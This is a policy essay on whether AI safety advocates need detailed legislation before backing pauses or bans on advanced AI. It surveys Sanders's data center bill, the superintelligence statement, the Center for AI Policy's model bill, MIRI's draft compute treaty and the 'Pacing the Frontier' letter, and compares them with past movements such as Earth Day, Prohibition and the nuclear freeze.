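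Experts mostly respond in one of four ways. They can withhold support until they see the details, since a badly designed halt to AI development might do harm. They can treat the advocate's demand as a mandate and leave officials to design the law. They can write the law themselves. Or they can keep their distance, so that the public doesn't blame them for the advocate's mistakes.

### Asking for the details first

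Leicht argues forcefully for withholding support in *Press Play To Continue*, published in March 2026, shortly after Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced their bill to halt data center construction. He says even people who care only about catastrophic risk should oppose a pause, because if the United States stopped alone, the chips, money and researchers would eventually end up abroad, where American voters have no influence. A useful pause therefore needs a treaty. But a treaty could take many years, and politicians could pass a domestic halt before the next presidential primaries. He expects them to pass the halt and put off the treaty.

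He also expects safety advocates to lose disputes over the details, because their allies in any coalition big enough to pass a halt would have more voters and lobbyists behind them. Safety advocates might get a halt without a ban on chip exports, or limits on released products but not on the systems companies use internally.

*Contra Leicht on AI Pauses*, a reply to Leicht's essay, objects that he treats a pause as a random redraw from a fixed set of possible futures. That seems to be a weakness, because the people designing a pause could try to preserve the conditions he likes, such as democratic control of the chip supply. A reader of the reply points out that Sanders's bill already restricts chip exports. Leicht knew this and thought the restrictions wouldn't work, since supply chains move and many chips are already abroad. His prediction about what the coalition would trade away is still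 untested, because nobody has had to negotiate over the bill.

Leicht's own plan also lacks some detail. It starts with transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, then adds independent audits, and ends with fixes for whatever problems the audits reveal. He leaves that last step open. The earlier steps would do little harm if the last one never came, but he thinks a halt without a treaty would do a lot of harm. His test is whether an unfinished version of a policy would be safe, which is more reasonable than expecting every advocate to have a finished law.

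### The superintelligence statement

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, published a one-sentence call to prohibit the development of superintelligence. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that the work could proceed "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supported it. The signers included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry, Meghan and Steve Bannon, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The blogger Zvi counted 32,214 signatures soon afterward in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*.

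The statement included a goal and a means of achieving it, but it didn't define a threshold or name an enforcer. Dean Ball, who had helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, replied that any real policy to carry it out "would not feel nice to sign." Stopping everyone from building superintelligence would require some form of global coordination, and he feared the power this would create.

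Ball said he would have kept quiet if the statement had simply called for never building superintelligence. The condition for lifting the ban bothered him more. In *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, a debate hosted by Shapira, he argued that researchers can't find out whether such a system is safe without building at least large parts of it. Under a ban, he said, only an officially approved group could do that, and it would have a monopoly. His objection surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed the statement. Kokotajlo imagined that the drafters had added the condition as a concession to people like Ball.

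The statement's defenders thought Ball was asking for the wrong thing. The blogger Scott Alexander argued that people can first show each other that they care about a problem and work out specific plans later. He also asked why the version Ball feared would be worse than doing nothing. Zvi, who signed the statement, says its purpose is to create "common knowledge", so that people who privately oppose superintelligence learn that many others do too, and that they all know this about each other.

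Max Tegmark, the institute's co-founder, compared the statement to the campaign against child labor, whose supporters could call for a ban before defining "child" or "labor." In the debate, he said that a law wouldn't need to define superintelligence at all. It could list harms that society won't accept, such as helping terrorists make bioweapons, and require companies to convince independent experts that their systems wouldn't cause those harms. He said the law on nuclear reactors works this way, because it sets a maximum risk of a meltdown and lets companies choose the design.

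He also used the example of thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness that caused severe birth defects, but wrongly said it had harmed more than 100,000 American babies. The Food and Drug Administration kept it off the American market at the time, and most of the roughly 10,000 affected children were born in other countries. The real history helps his argument, because Frances Kelsey, the agency's reviewer, didn't need a legal definition of the harm to hold up the drug. She acted on weak safety evidence and reports of nerve damage, before doctors had linked the drug to birth defects.

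Ball answered that Tegmark was now proposing a licensing system instead of a ban. He doubted that a regulator could write safety standards for a technology with so many uses, and thought that businesses threatened by AI would get the regulator to add rules against job losses. But he accepted that lawsuits can't deal with a disaster whose damage exceeds everything a company owns, and that some public policy beyond liability makes sense for such cases. The two men disagreed less about whether government has a role than the argument over the statement had suggested. They learned this by discussing details, though they might never have debated without the vague statement.

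### The groups that wrote the details

In June 2023, four volunteers with no political experience started the Center for AI Policy to lobby Congress for strong safety laws. Jason Green-Lowe, who later became its director, suggests that the AI safety movement had just wasted an opportunity. That spring, warnings from people such as Sam Altman and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio had alarmed Congress, but the movement had no concrete policy to offer and no network of lobbyists to support one. If Green-Lowe is right, some of the world's best-known AI experts lacked policy detail, a weakness that people now criticize in celebrities and protesters.

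The center published a complete model bill in April 2024 and revised it a year later to appeal more to Republicans. Developers of the most advanced systems would have to pay for private audits, and a small federal office could block a release if it found an audit inadequate. The bill would also give the government emergency powers over an AI system that was escaping human control. Wholesalers would have to report sales of 100 or more specialized AI chips in a quarter, so the government would know who had the chips if it ever wanted to order a pause.

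Green-Lowe agreed that a global moratorium would protect people better than audits if governments could enforce it. But when his staff mentioned a ban to congressional aides, they got "blank stares" and the meeting soon ended. When they proposed audits, aides invited them back. By spring 2025 they had held 406 meetings, and three offices had accepted their edits to bills, though none of those bills passed. The FRONTIER Act later included outside audits and emergency powers too. The resemblance suggests that his group had chosen ideas Congress could use, though it doesn't prove that the group influenced the act.

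The group needed about $1.6 million a year and had about $150,000 left in May 2025. Open Philanthropy, Longview Philanthropy and several other donors had turned it down. Green-Lowe says none of them offered a specific criticism. Some told him they had better options, that politics no longer seemed an effective way to promote AI safety, or that other people had advised against funding the group. Kraus soon announced in *AI Policy Weekly #77* that the center was closing for lack of money.

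This is only weak evidence that donors didn't value policy detail. They were funding a great deal of research on AI governance, which is detailed even if it seldom takes the form of a bill. They avoided funding open lobbying for strict, binding rules. They may also have doubted this particular organization, since much of its original team left early and former staff have admitted that it hired too quickly. One reader of Green-Lowe's appeal suggested that donors feared bad publicity after the press attacked safety groups over their funding.

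Donors' attitudes changed quickly. Anthropic's $40 million gift to Public First would have funded the Center for AI Policy for 25 years.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit led by Nate Soares, was among those that declined to fund the center. It has worked out the details of a halt, and in November 2025 its researchers published a draft international agreement, to be led by the United States and China. Countries would forbid training runs of more than 10²⁴ computing operations and track AI chips to check that nobody was cheating. Because the draft limits computing power, it avoids Ball's problem of how to define superintelligence.

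The limit is a hundredth of California's threshold for a frontier model. GPT-4 probably took about twenty times as much computing as the agreement would allow. Someone could sign the one-sentence statement thinking it would affect only future systems, then find that a serious plan for carrying it out would bar companies from training another GPT-4. The researchers set the limit low because better methods keep reducing the computing a dangerous system would need. But Ball was right that the detailed version is harder to sign.

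### How people received Sanders

Many people in AI safety welcomed Sanders well before he proposed anything. In 2025 he told an interviewer that very knowledgeable people feared humans would not be able to control AI. *Bernie Sanders (I-VT) mentions AI loss of control risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, called him plausibly one of the most prominent politicians to publicly express such worries. In February 2026, Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky met him at their institute's office, according to Transformer. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* describes a protest in San Francisco the next month, where the lead organizer and others said excitedly that "we have Bernie on our side."

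Sanders spoke about the danger in general terms. At Stanford, according to Gambino's *‘Slow this thing down’*, he said that Congress and the public had "not a clue" about the scale and speed of the change. His op-ed *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear* (Office of Senator Bernie Sanders) lists extinction alongside deepfakes, electric bills and scarce water. Some safety advocates think the complaint about water is greatly exaggerated, and Understanding AI agrees. These advocates therefore had an ally they thought was right about the most important point, though wrong about a smaller one that mattered to many of his supporters.

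Sanders's critics on the left objected more to his views on extinction than to gaps in his policy. *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole* (Bender and Hanna, 2026), by two longtime critics of AI hype, mocked his "descent into doomerism." Brian Merchant, who writes about AI and labor, told Understanding AI that Sanders's comments on existential risk were "alienating among certain people on the labor left." When Sanders invited two Chinese experts to discuss AI safety, a Washington Post editorial called his idea of cooperation a dangerous fantasy, according to Pekingnology. Specifying a computing threshold would not have won over any of these critics. Details matter more to people who accept that the danger is real but doubt the remedy, such as moderate senators deciding how to vote.

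Michaël Trazzi, who organized the San Francisco protest, deliberately avoided details and asked companies only to commit to a pause if all the others did the same. About 200 people came, compared with about 25 at earlier American AI safety protests. Trazzi had made a similar demand the previous September during a hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's office. Four months later, a journalist asked Demis Hassabis, the company's chief executive, whether he would support a pause that every company joined, and he answered, "I think so." The condition made it easier for Hassabis to agree, but his answer doesn't oblige Google to do anything.

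### Keeping a distance, and what radicals do for moderates

The Center for AI Safety hired John Sherman as its director of public engagement and parted with him a little over two weeks later. Transformer reports that clips had surfaced of him telling podcast listeners that the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to go to the labs and "burn them down." Sherman said he regretted the language. The center was responding to talk of violence rather than to missing policy detail, and few organizations would have acted differently. It's harder to decide how closely to associate with peaceful advocates whose demands are vague or extreme.

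In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published a letter calling for a pause of at least six months on training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. Zvi was glad to see it and now regrets that. Two months later the Center for AI Safety published a milder statement, signed by Altman, Amodei and Hassabis, that only called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Zvi thinks the pause letter weakened this statement, because opponents have used the letter ever since to mock anyone worried about advanced AI.

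Sociologists call this a negative radical flank effect. The radical flank is the part of a movement with the most extreme demands or methods, and it can hurt the moderates by association or help them by making them look reasonable. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) tested this in two online experiments with 2,772 people, one about animal rights and the other about climate change. In each experiment, participants read the same description of a moderate group, along with a description of another group in the same movement that was either radical or not.

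People supported the moderate group more when the other group used radical tactics, because the moderates seemed less radical by comparison and people identified with them more. A radical agenda alone did not have this effect. But earlier experiments by Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff found that extreme protest reduces support for the people who use it.

A study of a real protest in Britain found a similar result. Ostarek and colleagues surveyed 1,415 people before and after Just Stop Oil disrupted London's orbital motorway in November 2022. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group. The study was not a randomized experiment, so something else might explain the link.

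There seems to be no comparable experiment on AI safety, and the existing ones apply only in part. Sanders has a radical agenda but uses conventional tactics such as speeches and bills, so the experiments give little reason to expect him to make moderate proposals more popular. A blockade of an AI company's office would be closer to what the researchers tested. The researchers also measured the opinions of ordinary people, while AI safety advocates need the votes of senators, who may worry more about whom they appear to agree with.

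Leicht thinks the effect can't help AI safety, because the radicals had no moderate partners to benefit. He writes that moderate Democrats such as Mark Warner and John Fetterman rejected the data center bill's whole premise within hours of its introduction, using words like "idiocy" and "China First." A moderate who borrowed from Sanders would also be more likely to adopt his concerns about jobs than those about extinction.

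That description of Congress was fair in March 2026, but within months Jay Obernolte, Lori Trahan and others had proposed audits aimed specifically at catastrophic risk. Sanders may have made them look sensible by comparison. The Hugging Face breach probably had a larger effect, though nobody has separated the two.

### Pacing the Frontier

On July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that breach, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier." They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for slowing automated AI development. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes this as a request for the ability to slow down if necessary. Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counts 1,224 signers, including Dario Amodei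 and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

Signing evidently still carried some risk or embarrassment. On a copy of the list from the first day, 267 of the 1,134 signers were anonymous (akrolsmir 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). By a rough count that Zvi reproduces, signers made up nearly 10 percent of Anthropic's staff but only about 2 percent of Google DeepMind's.

These employees know more about the most advanced AI than almost anyone, but their letter contains less policy detail than Sanders's data center bill. The letter doesn't describe the tools, say who would decide to use them or suggest how much slower development should go. The signers disagreed about these questions. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world might urgently want an internationally coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. A colleague who posts as viemccoy supported the letter but opposed stopping. Another,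 Geoff Penington, mentioned that a coordinated slowdown would raise antitrust problems, since the law restricts agreements between competitors. The letter doesn't say how to solve these problems.

Zvi thinks the ambiguity was deliberate and wise, because a more explicit letter would have attracted fewer important signers. Soares called it "softpedaling," but he mainly objected that the letter was vague about the danger. He suspected readers would take "emerging risks" to mean recent hacking incidents, while many signers meant the end of humanity.

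Ball, who had joined OpenAI by then, signed too. He said he didn't know whether slowing down would ever be necessary, but that it would be negligent not to have a plan for it. This fits with his criticism of the superintelligence statement, which called for a ban before anyone had agreed on how it would work. The letter asked the government to help find out how a slowdown could work.

The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) lists the main criticisms of the letter. Critics called it a bid for favorable regulation and an empty gesture, said it was naive about China, and asked why companies needed Washington to stop work they could stop themselves. The list doesn't mention the lack of legislation. In *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026), O'Callahan wrote that every signer he knew was sincere. Altman, whose company endorsed the letter, had already told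 a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development," according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), but he also didn't explain how.

In a September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on AI companies to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework." Although these lawmakers had written detailed AI laws, they left the framework's design to others.

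| Proposal | What it asks for | Main question it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence statement | A ban until scientists and the public agree to lift it | What counts as superintelligence |
| Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez's bill | A halt to data center construction until Congress passes AI laws | What those laws should require |
| Pacing the Frontier | Tools for slowing AI development | When to use them, and who decides |
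| Center for AI Policy's model bill | Audits, and an office that can block releases | How to get it through Congress |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement | A limit on computing power for training | How to get the United States and China to sign |

The two detailed proposals cover nearly every question but don't include a plan for getting adopted. The vague proposals attracted the signatures and the news coverage.

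### Movements that left the drafting to specialists

Other movements have won laws without writing them. About 20 million Americans took part in the first Earth Day in April 1970, at thousands of events that didn't share a single bill. By the end of the year, Congress had passed a Clean Air Act that required car makers to cut major pollutants by 90 percent. The Senate approved its version 73 to 0. The marchers didn't need to know how to set an emissions standard, because Senator Edmund Muskie and his staff had worked on air pollution for years. AI safety has far fewer such people in Congress, so losing even a small group that drafted bills mattered.

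Tegmark's example of child labor is less encouraging. By the time Congress acted in 1916, reformers had investigators, lawyers and model state laws, and the federal bill named specific ages and working hours. The Supreme Court still struck the law down in 1918 because it relied on Congress's power over trade between states, and in 1922 the Court rejected a second law that used a tax instead. Lasting federal limits came only in 1938. The public could set the goal without legal knowledge, but a flawed legal basis helped delay protection by two decades. If superintelligence arrives soon, as some people expect, a similar delay would be too long.

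Prohibition shows what can happen when supporters leave a key word undefined. The Eighteenth Amendment banned "intoxicating liquors" without defining them. Congress then set the limit at half a percent of alcohol, in a law that the Anti-Saloon League's lawyer helped write. Some of the amendment's supporters had expected to keep beer and light wine. Leicht likewise expects safety advocates who support a pause not to get the version they want, because groups with bigger lobbies would have more say over the details.

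The campaign for a nuclear freeze is perhaps the closest parallel, since it asked rival powers to halt a dangerous technology together. Its founder, Randall Forsberg, was a defense researcher, but most supporters knew only the basic demand that both superpowers stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. In 1983 the House passed a nonbinding freeze resolution by 278 to 149. The superpowers never agreed to a freeze, but their negotiators took a quite different approach, and in 1987 the two countries signed a treaty that eliminated a class of missiles. Historians disagree about how much credit the movement deserves, but its simple demand didn't prevent a more technical agreement.

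Advocates don't need to know the policy details if someone who shares their goal does and has a draft ready when politicians want one. Green-Lowe expected Congress to act only after a mass movement had grown or a disaster had frightened it, so he wanted a well-understood bill to be available by then.

### The charge of gatekeeping

Transformer's article about "normies," or ordinary people outside the field, accuses AI safety of excluding the public by design. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told the magazine that Leicht's reluctance to involve the public was typical of a kind of "anti-politics." He argued that Congress will deal with AI one way or another, and that the organized groups that show up will shape the result. In a survey of 17 AI safety experts two years earlier, being too insular was among the most common answers to a question about the community's mistakes. One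 reader commented on the article that newcomers who don't share the field's pessimism are "made to feel crazy or ostracized."

Another reader argued that unemployment is a problem of AI governance and has little to do with safety, and that it makes no sense to prioritize the people most affected by extinction, because extinction would affect everyone equally. This is a good reason to keep the two subjects separate in a research program, but a weaker reason to turn away a laid-off worker who also wants Congress to require safety tests.

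The charge of gatekeeping is partly fair. Knowing how to set a computing threshold doesn't entitle anyone to decide how much risk other people should accept, and a voter can have a sound opinion on that without technical training. Requiring policy expertise would also exclude many AI safety experts. Green-Lowe found that philosophers and computer scientists, the people most likely to have a record of supporting AI safety, were among the least likely to have the skills for working with Congress. He hired some of them along with experienced lobbyists and had each group teach the other.

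Asking what would happen if only the United States stopped isn't gatekeeping, because supporters of a pause should want to know that as much as opponents do. The question is unfair only when experts ask protesters but not their own colleagues. The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" have a partial defense for leaving the details to others. They asked the government to prepare for a slowdown, while Sanders wants a halt now, which leaves less time to work the details out.
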